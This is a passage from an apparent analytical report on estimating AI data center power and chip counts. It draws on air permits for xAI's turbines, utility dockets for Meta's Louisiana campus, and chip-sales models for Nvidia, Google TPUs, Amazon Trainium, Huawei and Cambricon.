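Permits can also miss equipment that a company is already running. xAI began operating Colossus 1 in Memphis in June 2024, partly on power from gas turbines it had brought to the site.

Later accounts disagree about whether these turbines had permits. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and then exceeded that number. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the two xAI sites, also describes 15 turbines as the original allowance. But in August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department confirmed that the turbines had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). Wittenberg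 (2025) found in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that none of the turbines had one until July 2025. The number 15 may come from the permit that the county granted that month.

Officials and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represented the NAACP, disagreed over whether xAI needed a permit for its turbines. Fortune (2025) reported that officials cited an exemption that let the turbines run for up to 364 days without one. The SELC replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that xAI had passed 364 days anyway.

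| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | xAI begins operating Colossus 1, with no air permit for its turbines |
| Winter 2024–25 | xAI applies for a permit |
| March 2025 | A flight for SELC photographs 35 turbines |
| July 1, 2025 | A satellite image shows at least 24 turbines |
| July 2, 2025 | The county permits 15 permanent turbines |
| October 19, 2025 | A satellite image shows 12 turbines |
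| December 15, 2025 | The county's air pollution board upholds the permit |

Hardiman reports in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution* that xAI's plan to use turbines in the long term became public only when the newspaper obtained the permit application. But an analyst relying on county permits in spring 2025 would have found no approved turbines, although the site had 35.

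The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) calls the earlier turbines unlawful, but the county continued to defend its decisions. The NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit, but the county's air board rejected the appeal 6 to 1, according to the Tri-State Defender.

The 12 turbines counted from above in October were within the limit in xAI's permit, and the Federation of American Scientists takes this as a sign that xAI was complying with the permit. But the permit also covers pollution controls on the turbines, and an overhead count doesn't show whether those were working.

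### The turbines in Southaven

xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, repeated the approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators there treated turbines on trailers as mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. Thermal drone footage in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* shows turbines running there without one.

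With no permits to consult, observers reached different counts of xAI's turbines. The groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW, in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may be because xAI added turbines that spring.

In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. Cleanview lists them by model:

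17 × 16.5 MW + 16 × 35 MW + 8 × 50 MW ≈ 1,240 MW

The permanent turbines in the permit have a total capacity close to that of the temporary turbines, but they are separate machines, and xAI had not installed any of them by mid-May. An analyst who assumed that the permit described the working turbines would have been nearly right about the power, but only by coincidence.

In the lawsuit, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. This supported Cleanview's finding that Colossus 2 had no utility power at the time.

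On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which takes its quotation of the ruling from CNBC. Earlier that month, she had also rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the suit. Neither decision settles whether xAI broke the law. Separately, the permit board upheld the permit for the permanent turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

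Federal rules for turbines may still change. The NAACP quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency as saying that it has historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. But the law firm Clark Hill notes that the agency's 2026 notice on turbines also raises the possibility of treating them as "nonroad engines", a category of mobile equipment. If the agency did so, trackers might lose the permit record for temporary turbines and have to rely more on images.

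### Hidden names and missing records

A permit doesn't always name the company behind a data center. The air permits for Google's site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, are under the name Hatchworks LLC, so a search for "Google" could easily miss them. Green (2026), in *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators*, reports that the state let Hatchworks add 140 generators, for a total of more than 175. In Michigan City, Indiana, a company called Lavendar Fields Holdings LLC won approval for 70 generators. ABC57's *IDEM approves air permit request for Michigan City data center* describes the company as a suspected shell company for a large technology firm.

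An analyst can estimate a site's power without knowing the owner, but computing capacity is harder to estimate because the owner is one of the main clues to the type of chip. Identifying the owner correctly may still not be enough, because the owner may rent the chips to another company under a secret contract.

Local officials sometimes sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, which can keep a company's name out of public meetings until a project is well advanced. Companies can also ask agencies to redact trade secrets from their applications. The federal Clean Air Act doesn't let them withhold emissions data on those grounds, which helps explain why generator details are often public even when other information is withheld.

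Permits also go out of date. In Mount Pleasant, Microsoft followed its 2024 application with one for six more data centers and new conditions for two others, according to Wisconsin DNR's *Public Notice of an Air Pollution Control Permit Application Review*. Installed equipment can also differ from the permit. Indiana regulators found in June 2026 that Amazon had installed two 1,600 kW generators near New Carlisle where they had approved 1,500 kW models, WVPE (2026) reported. The difference in power is trivial, but the regulators also found that Amazon had started operating equipment without first filing the required affidavit of construction. This matters more to trackers because the affidavit could help date a building's completion.

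Some records are not available. Local governments differ in what they publish online, and rules vary even more between countries, though trackers can use Ireland's public planning registers much like American land-use records. Formal requests don't always help. In a letter about Colossus 1, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024) wrote that several attempts to obtain documents on the turbines had produced nothing relevant. The letter therefore cited a news report for the turbines' possible make and size, and that report apparently relied on satellite images from a social media user with no connection to xAI.

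## Utility filings, grid requests and on-site power

Before a data center can draw power from the grid, its developer has to request it from a utility. The request and the decisions that follow create records separate from the building and generator permits. These records can reveal a project's size years before it opens, but they don't cover electricity that a company generates for itself. Trackers can look for evidence of that generation from the companies that supply the turbines.

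### From a request to delivered power

The process starts with a large-load request, an application to connect a very large electricity user. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility that serves xAI's Colossus 1, described its procedure in a public notice (MLGW, 2025). The utility counts any load of 5 MW or more as large. The applicant pays for a system impact study, in which engineers work out whether the new load would endanger the supply to existing customers and which lines and substations the site would need. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that supplies Memphis with electricity, then has to approve the load.

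A utility that wants to build power plants for a customer usually has to apply to a state regulator. The regulator keeps a docket, a case file of applications, testimony and rulings, and much of it is public. Other records are less detailed. Grid operators, which run the transmission network across a region, include expected large loads in their demand forecasts but generally don't name the customers. Utilities with shareholders often mention new data center contracts in their earnings statements, because the contracts will bring in revenue.

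| Step | Where it may become public | What a tracker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Grid operator's load forecast, utility notice | Megawatts requested, often without a name |
| Grid study | Utility notice | Lines and substations the site needs |
| Signed contract | Regulator's docket, utility's earnings statement | Length, start date, sometimes size |
| New power plants | Regulator's docket | Capacity, cost and target dates of the plants |
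| Substation | Satellite images, utility notice | Rough size, progress of construction |
| Delivery | Utility notice, electricity bills | Power available or energy used |

### The grid connection in Memphis

xAI asked for 300 MW of grid power at Colossus 1, in two steps of 150 MW. On May 5, 2025, MLGW reported how far each had come.

| | First 150 MW | Second 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Impact study | Complete | Complete |
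| Transmission upgrades | Complete | Identified |
| New substation | Built | Under construction |
| TVA board's approval | Given | Pending |
| Power | Delivered | Expected by December 2025 |

The first 150 MW came through two substations, 8 MW from an old one next door and 142 MW from a new one that xAI paid for. Several records are consistent on the timing. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was still waiting for the new substation and using temporary generators. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI's electricity bills rose in April as the company appeared to connect fully to the new substation. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates the full operation of the site's first phase to May 1.

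Crews were building the second new substation while TVA's board was still deciding whether to approve the power it would carry. An analyst could tell from satellite images of the construction that xAI expected more power, but not whether anyone had agreed to supply it.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated this substation at about 150 MW because it looked about as large as the first new one. But the first one, which MLGW had labeled as 150 MW in July 2024, delivered 142 MW, so a substation's apparent size is only a rough guide to how much power a customer gets. In May 2026, Cleanview judged from newer images that the second substation was complete and estimated the site's grid power at 300 MW.

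xAI's electricity bills reflect the grid energy it used and exclude power from its turbines. They averaged $4.5 million a month in 2025, or about $54 million in total. If xAI paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 900,000 megawatt-hours, a year-round average of 103 MW. At 8 cents, the average would be 77 MW. Both prices are assumptions, and the average includes the months before the new substation was fully connected, so neither figure is a good estimate of the site's capacity. xAI has also agreed to use less grid power when demand is high, which would lower the bills further without changing the number of chips.

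### Entergy's filings for Meta

Regulatory dockets contain far more detail, and Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a good example. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, applied on October 30, 2024, to build new gas plants for a single customer. The docket revealed the data center's location and the 1,500 MW of generation planned beside it. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* reported on the project from the filing while the customer was still unknown. Meta announced the site in December, more than a month after the application, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025).

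Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) identifies the customer as Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, and puts Meta's investment at $10 billion or more. The motion was on file by the following August, when the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state regulator, approved the plants. In March 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more plants for a second data center next door, owned by another Meta subsidiary, Evest LLC.

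| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | October 2024 | March 2026 |
| New gas generation | 2,262 MW in three units | About 5,300 MW in seven units |
| Target dates for the plants | 2028 and 2029 | March 2030 to June 2031 |
| Data center at full load | By 2029 | September 2031 |
| Initial contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Data center's peak load | Redacted | Redacted |

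The public versions of both cases omit the peak load, the most useful number for a tracker, but it can still be partly inferred from the surrounding text. *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (Glick, 2025), a consultant's analysis for the Sierra Club, discusses how Entergy would serve the part of Meta's load that the first three plants could not cover, so the load must have been above 2,262 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that means more than 1,885 MW of IT power, well above any site now operating in Epoch AI's database. Glick also notes that Entergy had raised its figure for Meta's load since the original application, without asking for more plants.

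The same reasoning doesn't work for the second application. Burgess (2026), an energy consultant who testified for two groups in the case, explains that Entergy sized its portfolio both to serve the data center and to meet its own capacity obligations, which include a reserve margin. The plants' 5,300 MW could be more or less than Meta will draw. In the first case, too, the settlement treats the plants as serving all of Entergy's customers, so a tracker shouldn't assume a power plant's capacity equals a data center's.

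The two advocacy groups tried to get better evidence, and in July 2026 a judge ordered Meta to provide analysis or data to substantiate how much electricity it needs (Louisiana Public Service Commission transcript, 2026). Meta objected that the information could reveal proprietary technology and that the regulators didn't need it. The commissioners overturned the order 3 to 1 (WRKF, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026). They are due to vote on the seven plants on December 16, though opponents have asked a court to stop the vote (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, 2026).

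The data center can open before a plant's target date, because Entergy can supply the first buildings from existing plants or buy power elsewhere. Meta planned to take electricity for construction from 2025 and increase its use until 2029. In the second case, the load also starts to grow before all seven plants are due.

The plants' own completion dates may slip. S&P Global reported that Entergy's representatives expected the first three plants and their transmission lines to take three to four years to build. Burgess considers the schedule for the next seven risky because Entergy would be building many of them at once, and he recommends that regulators approve only the first two for now. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) found that one of the plants already approved was over its original budget, which makes the concern more credible, although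 a cost overrun doesn't necessarily mean a delay. Under the 2025 settlement, Entergy has to update the commission's staff on construction every quarter and notify the commission immediately if a completion date moves, so a docket can remain useful long after the vote.

### Requests that never become data centers

Most requests include less detail than this, and adding them up gives a poor forecast. A developer who wants the earliest possible connection may ask several utilities about the same project. If a company plans one 1 GW campus and files in four places, the requests total 4 GW, but at least 3 GW will never be built. The utilities may not notice, since each sees only its own applicants and a developer can use a different company name in each place.

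Speculators also secure some land and apply for power without a tenant, chips or the money to build, hoping to sell the site to someone who doesn't want to start the process from scratch. Their requests can look much like those of a serious developer, and some may succeed if an AI company buys the site.

A power request can mislead forecasters even when the developer builds the data center. xAI first asked MLGW for 260 MW at Colossus 2, then discussed options of up to 1.1 GW, but by May 2025 it had not submitted a final request and MLGW was not studying one. A year later, Cleanview found that the site still had no utility power. A forecast that included 1.1 GW of grid demand for the site would have been too high by the full amount, although xAI did build the data center.

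This uncertainty makes it hard to draw conclusions about individual sites from regional or national forecasts. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, compared with 4% to 5% today. Plans that have moved beyond a request are also uncertain. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online within two years.

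Utilities can discourage weak requests by making applicants pay early. In Memphis, the applicant has to pay for the impact study, and xAI also paid for the upgrades and new substations. Deposits also help by making it expensive to hold a place in several queues at once. They probably deter speculators more than hyperscalers, for whom even a large deposit is small compared with the cost of a campus.

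A long contract is a much stronger commitment. In the first Louisiana case, Meta has to pay a minimum monthly charge for 15 years even if it uses no electricity, and a termination fee equal to the remaining value of the contract if it leaves early. Burgess still considers the protections in the second case too weak. He wants collateral or insurance worth at least half of the plants' remaining value, partly because the data center's load may grow more slowly than planned. He is concerned about what other customers might have to pay, but slower growth also matters to trackers, because the contract makes it costly for Meta to abandon the site without obliging it to fill the buildings with chips by a certain date.

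When forecasting computing capacity, it makes sense to count contracted power separately from requested power and to give little weight to a request with no completed study or named customer.

### Turbine suppliers' filings

On-site power can be almost absent from grid records. *xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis article by Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), reports 119 air-cooled chillers at the site in August 2025, enough to cool roughly 200 MW, but no visible substation or turbines. The electricity came over medium-voltage lines from turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which were at the center of the later permit dispute.

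xAI rented many of these turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and so has to report to investors. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues put its order book at 1,700 MW. xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of that, or 67%. About 240 MW was at Colossus 1, and the other 900 MW was to belong to a joint venture, with Solaris owning 50.1% and xAI 49.9%. The venture had spent $112 million on equipment in the second quarter alone. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

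These figures gave outsiders a fairly good idea of xAI's plans when the utility had no final request from it. They were less useful for estimating how much power was already running. Ontiveros and colleagues found only about 460 MW installed or under construction, including seven 35 MW turbines operating in Southaven. Solaris said it was renting some capacity from third parties to meet demand, so a tracker who added up several suppliers' fleets could count the same turbine twice.

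The order book turned out to understate the turbine capacity at Colossus 2. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted roughly 1.3 GW of turbines in Southaven, some 400 MW more than the joint venture's share and about a year ahead of Solaris's date. xAI had evidently found turbines elsewhere. Its parent company, SpaceX, disclosed that it had agreed in April to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and had signed further turbine purchases worth $925 million through 2029. When a data center owner starts buying turbines instead of renting them, the evidence appears in the owner's filings rather than the supplier's.

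Orders placed directly with manufacturers can appear even earlier. Cleanview lists an xAI order, which Elon Musk confirmed, for 1,900 MW of large turbines from Doosan Enerbility. A tracker shouldn't add these to the 1.3 GW already in Southaven when counting current capacity. The new turbines may also replace some of the temporary ones.

### From available power to a limit on chips

A data center's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run, so a tracker that has found all of the supply can calculate the maximum. At Colossus 1, the full 300 MW of grid power would support about 147,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.4. Ontiveros and colleagues reported roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s there, plus about 30,000 GB200s. At full rated power and the same peak PUE, those chips would need about 495 MW. The 12 remaining turbines that Cleanview counted add 198 MW to the grid supply, for a total of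 498 MW, which is just enough. The site's batteries don't raise this maximum, because they store electricity without generating any.

Colossus 2 is a better test because all its power came from turbines. The table is based on Cleanview's figure of 1.3 GW and the assumption that every chip is a GB200.

| | Peak PUE 1.2 | Peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,083 MW | 929 MW |
| Maximum GB200 chips | 518,000 | 444,000 |
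| Computing capacity | 1.31 million H100e | 1.12 million H100e |

Cleanview describes the data center as housing roughly 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, which is more than either column allows. Construction was continuing, so the number may include chips that were still to be installed. But the site could also have had enough power for all of them. If all 550,000 were GB200s, they could run together as long as they averaged no more than 81% to 94% of their rated power, and servers often draw less than their rating. A site may therefore run somewhat more chips than the columns show. It may also have power for fewer, because an operator may keep some turbines as spares, and turbines produce less in hot weather.

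Power records don't show which type of chip a data center uses, and the same electricity would support little more than half as much computing capacity with H100s as with GB200s. They also don't show whether the chips are training models or serving customers, and they may not identify the company using the chips. For example, the electricity at both Colossus sites is for xAI's data centers, but SpaceX's filing showed that Anthropic had agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity at both.

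## Chip sales and supply-chain data

Trackers can use chip sellers' financial reports to estimate which chips exist. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and an analyst who can estimate prices can convert that revenue into a number of chips of each type. These estimates cover all buyers worldwide but don't show where the chips went.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) presents Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip sales estimates, which now covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. The dataset aims to count chips that a buyer has received and could install, so some of them are not yet running.

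### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into "compute", which is mostly GPUs and servers, and "networking", the switches and cables that connect them. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure for each quarter and estimates the number of chips in each generation:

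Chips = compute revenue × hardware share × generation's share / average price per chip

The model uses a hardware share to exclude software and rented cloud services, which Nvidia also counts as compute revenue. These came to only about $2 billion in 2024, so the assumed share is 95% to 99% of compute revenue.

Epoch AI estimates each chip generation's share of revenue mostly from comments Nvidia's executives make when they present quarterly results. For example, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025, and at nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, were $4.6 billion that spring. Most of the remaining revenue came from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate those two chips, and it rounds sales of the L40, a cheaper data center GPU, down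 to zero.

The price of an H100 is hard to establish because Nvidia doesn't publish one and large customers negotiate discounts. In 2024, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000, while SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling them for $20,000 to $23,000. Epoch AI settled on $25,000 to $32,000 for that year.

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to work out how uncertainty in the inputs affects the chip count. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the estimate, and the range that holds the central 90% of results is the 90% interval. The interval's reliability therefore depends on the ranges the analysts chose.

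### Blackwell in the quarter ending January 2025

With $11 billion of revenue and an average price of $33,000 to $42,000, Nvidia would have sold roughly 300,000 Blackwell chips:

$11 billion / $37,200 ≈ 296,000

The price is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. Subtracting 3% of the revenue to account for software and cloud services would lower the result to about 287,000.

| Assumed price per chip | Blackwell chips | Computing capacity |
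|---|---|---|
| $33,000 | 333,000 | 840,000 H100e |
| $37,200 | 296,000 | 750,000 H100e |
| $42,000 | 262,000 | 660,000 H100e |

The lowest price implies 27% more chips than the highest. That range is fairly narrow compared with the margin Epoch AI allows for most of its power estimates from cooling equipment, which is a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

The dataset's figure for the same chips differs because it uses calendar quarters. Nvidia's quarter ended on January 26, so about 65 of its 91 days were in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that sales are steady within a quarter and splits them between calendar quarters by number of days. A January 2026 version of the dataset lists 201,198 B200s for the last three months of 2024, with a 90% interval of 171,886 to 234,850. Scaling that up from 65 days to 91 gives about 282,000 chips, close to the hand calculation.

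An error in how revenue is split between chip generations can matter more than an error in the price. Assigning $1 billion to Hopper at $28,200 a chip adds about 35,000 H100e to the estimate. Assigning it to Blackwell adds only 27,000 chips, but each counts for 2.53 H100e, for a total of 68,000 H100e. The risk is greatest in quarters when Nvidia is moving from one generation to the next and selling large numbers of both.

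Counting chips without regard to type is misleading for the same reason. For the first quarter of 2025, the dataset lists more H20s (about 362,000) than H100s and H200s combined (about 329,000), but the H20s added only 54,000 H100e, a sixth of what the H100s and H200s added.

### The server premium

Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers or racks, and the customer then also pays for processors, power supplies and other parts. This extra revenue per GPU is the server premium. An analyst who divides revenue by the price of a GPU without accounting for the premium will overestimate the number of chips sold.

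Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s sold for 38% more than the GPUs alone. At that premium, the other parts make up about 28% of the server's price. Their effect on Nvidia's total revenue is much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of its data center revenue. The extra parts would then be about 6% of that revenue, and some of them count as networking. Dell and Supermicro also report server sales, but adding those to Nvidia's revenue would count the same GPUs twice.

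The premium is harder to account for with Blackwell, since most of these chips go into 72-GPU racks. SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. If Nvidia had received that much for every Blackwell chip in the example quarter, $11 billion would correspond to only 225,000 to 250,000 chips. At the low end, Jensen Huang had said that a B200 alone would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

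Epoch AI's range of $33,000 to $42,000 lies between the two. The group considered $35,000 to $40,000 most plausible, then widened that range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled". This seems reasonable, but it means the Blackwell count depends partly on the analysts' judgment about how much of each rack's price ends up in Nvidia's compute revenue.

Nvidia later disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell GPUs it had shipped, which provides only a partly independent test of the model. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a code error that had made prices too high. The corrected model's estimate of Hopper shipments exceeded the number Nvidia had apparently shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its level before the fix.

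### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it gets, and it doesn't sell most of them, so analysts can't estimate the total by dividing TPU revenue by price. But Google buys the chips from Broadcom, a publicly traded company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. Analysts can use Broadcom's revenue to estimate how much Google spends on TPUs.

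Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that 65% to 70% came from custom AI processors and the rest from networking chips, which puts processor revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta, and Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending from the processor revenue and concludes that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

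Epoch AI then has to estimate the price of a TPU, and does so by working out what one costs to make. The model adds up the logic die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

Price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

Google's TPU v7, introduced in late 2025, costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to produce. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000. The Information reported the same figure, but one research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

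Epoch AI used this method for early 2026. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its second fiscal quarter and said that networking would be about 40% of it. If Google accounted for 85% of the remainder, it spent:

$10.7 billion × 60% × 85% ≈ $5.5 billion

At $12,000 each, that would buy about 455,000 TPU v7s. For the first calendar quarter of 2026, which partly overlaps with Broadcom's fiscal quarter, Epoch AI estimated 441,000 TPUs of two types, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The top of this interval is 2.4 times the bottom, compared with less than 1.4 times for the B200s in late 2024.

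The mix of TPU types adds a lot to the uncertainty. Google's v6e costs about 1.5 times as much as the older v5e but has nearly five times the computing capacity, or about three times as much per dollar. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates after experts persuaded it that production lines switch to new types faster than it had assumed. The revision, which also lowered Broadcom's assumed margins, changed the number of TPUs by only 5% but raised their total computing capacity by 36%.

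More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, twice as much as in the second quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip. This makes Google's share of Broadcom's revenue harder to isolate, because an analyst now has to subtract the uncertain spending of another large customer.

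### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon doesn't regularly report how many Trainium chips it has, but on February 5, 2026, it told investors that it had "1.4 million chips landed" of the second generation, Trainium2. Epoch AI uses this figure as its estimate for the end of 2025.

In the statement, "landed" could mean delivered or operating, and the count probably dates from early February rather than the end of the year. These ambiguities partly cancel, because deliveries would be higher than the count if "landed" means operating, while the year-end number would be lower if the count includes an extra month. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

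Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had to work from buildings. It estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle and Madison County data centers held about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. Amazon built both for the AI developer Anthropic. A model of the total then needs two more inputs:

Total = chips at the two sites / (sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

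Epoch AI used a SemiAnalysis estimate to put the sites' share at 70% to 85%, and guessed that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. This version of the model gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published estimate, from January 2026, was higher, at about 2.5 million. Epoch AI noted in the dataset that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million.

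In March 2026, Epoch AI replaced this estimate with Amazon's figure, cutting it from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The revision removed roughly 740,000 H100e, or about 5% of the first global total it had published.

The building estimates may have been accurate. If the two sites held 1.03 million chips, they had 74% of the 1.4 million, near the top of the 42% to 77% range that the two assumed shares allow. The more likely mistake was assuming that Amazon had many more Trainium2s elsewhere. Satellite images of the largest sites can support a minimum for a company's chips, but the total depends on a guess about how many it has at other sites.

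The newer Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, but as of February 2026 Epoch AI had left it out for lack of evidence. Morgan Stanley forecast in early 2025 that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates Ascend volumes by comparing the figures that banks, research firms and news outlets have published and choosing among them, rather than by using a revenue model. These sources disagree widely about 2025.

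| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of all types | |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate stays close to SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed than the other estimates, which appear only as numbers in news reports. The Commerce Department's low figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also relied on logic dies from TSMC and imported memory.

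Epoch AI converts its Huawei numbers into 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because at the same capacity per chip, Bernstein's volumes would give only about 390,000 H100e, well below its lower bound. Epoch AI warns in the dataset that the unit ranges for Huawei are "relatively unprincipled" and that readers shouldn't take them too literally.

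Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes its unit sales. Its annual report gives 117,436 units for 2025 across all products, including small "edge" chips for use outside data centers. The edge chips brought in 3.39 million yuan. Epoch AI estimates from the 2024 accounts that each one sells for about 471 yuan, which implies that Cambricon sold around 7,200 of them. The other 110,000 or so units are its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590.

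Cambricon's chip count is therefore better supported than Huawei's or Google's. The speed of its Siyuan 590 chip is less certain. Epoch AI uses a reported 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100e per chip, which puts 2025 sales at about 29,000 H100e. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips often run twice as fast at 8 bits. If this one does, each chip would equal 0.35 H100e and Cambricon's total would be a third higher, but the effect on the world total would be negligible.

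### How reliable the estimates are for each company

Uncertainty generally increases as trackers move away from reported revenue, but not in a straight line. It also depends on which input is missing.

| Chips | Basis for the volume | Weakest input | Estimate and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Nvidia's revenue | Price and split by generation | 201,000 in Q4 2024 (172,000 to 235,000) |
| Google TPU | Broadcom's revenue | Google's share, margin, mix of types | 441,000 in Q1 2026 (261,000 to 628,000) |
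| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon's disclosure | Meaning of "landed" | 1.4 million by end of 2025 (about 10% either way) |
| Huawei Ascend | Analysts' volumes | The volumes themselves | 530,000 H100e in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000) |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Annual report | Speed of the chip | 110,000 in 2025 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ranks its Nvidia estimates as the most certain and its Trainium estimates as the least. It describes the Trainium estimates as relying on indirect evidence, so the ranking appears to predate Amazon's disclosure. Huawei should probably rank last now. However, the disclosure covers only one chip generation at one date, so the Trainium estimate will become less certain again as Trainium3 replaces Trainium2, unless Amazon publishes another number.

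AMD, Nvidia's largest direct competitor, discloses less about its AI chip sales than Nvidia but more than Google. It reports data center revenue but combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. AMD said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, which gives a basis for estimating that year's sales. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only place Instinct's share between 25% and 40% of data center revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

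### Checking the totals against components

Analysts can also test a chip count by checking whether manufacturers made enough parts for that many chips. Three of the parts and processes are specialized enough to be useful for this check.

A factory makes the logic dies, which do the computing, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to the logic dies quickly. TSMC then places the logic dies and HBM side by side on a densely wired silicon base, using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much logic, HBM and CoWoS packaging is consumed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest US designers of AI chips.

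Epoch AI begins with the number of chips of each type and multiplies by the components that each one needs. It adds an allowance for parts that manufacturers spoil along the way. For HBM, which it measures in dollars:

HBM consumed = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

The packaging yield is the fraction of chips that survive packaging. The dataset has about 541,000 B300s, Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell chip, for the third quarter of 2025. Each has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so at $15 per gigabyte and with no losses they would need about $2.3 billion of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was $9.5 billion that quarter, so the B300 would account for about 25% of it. Because HBM goes into a chip about eight weeks before the sale, the actual model assigns two-thirds of the memory to the previous quarter.

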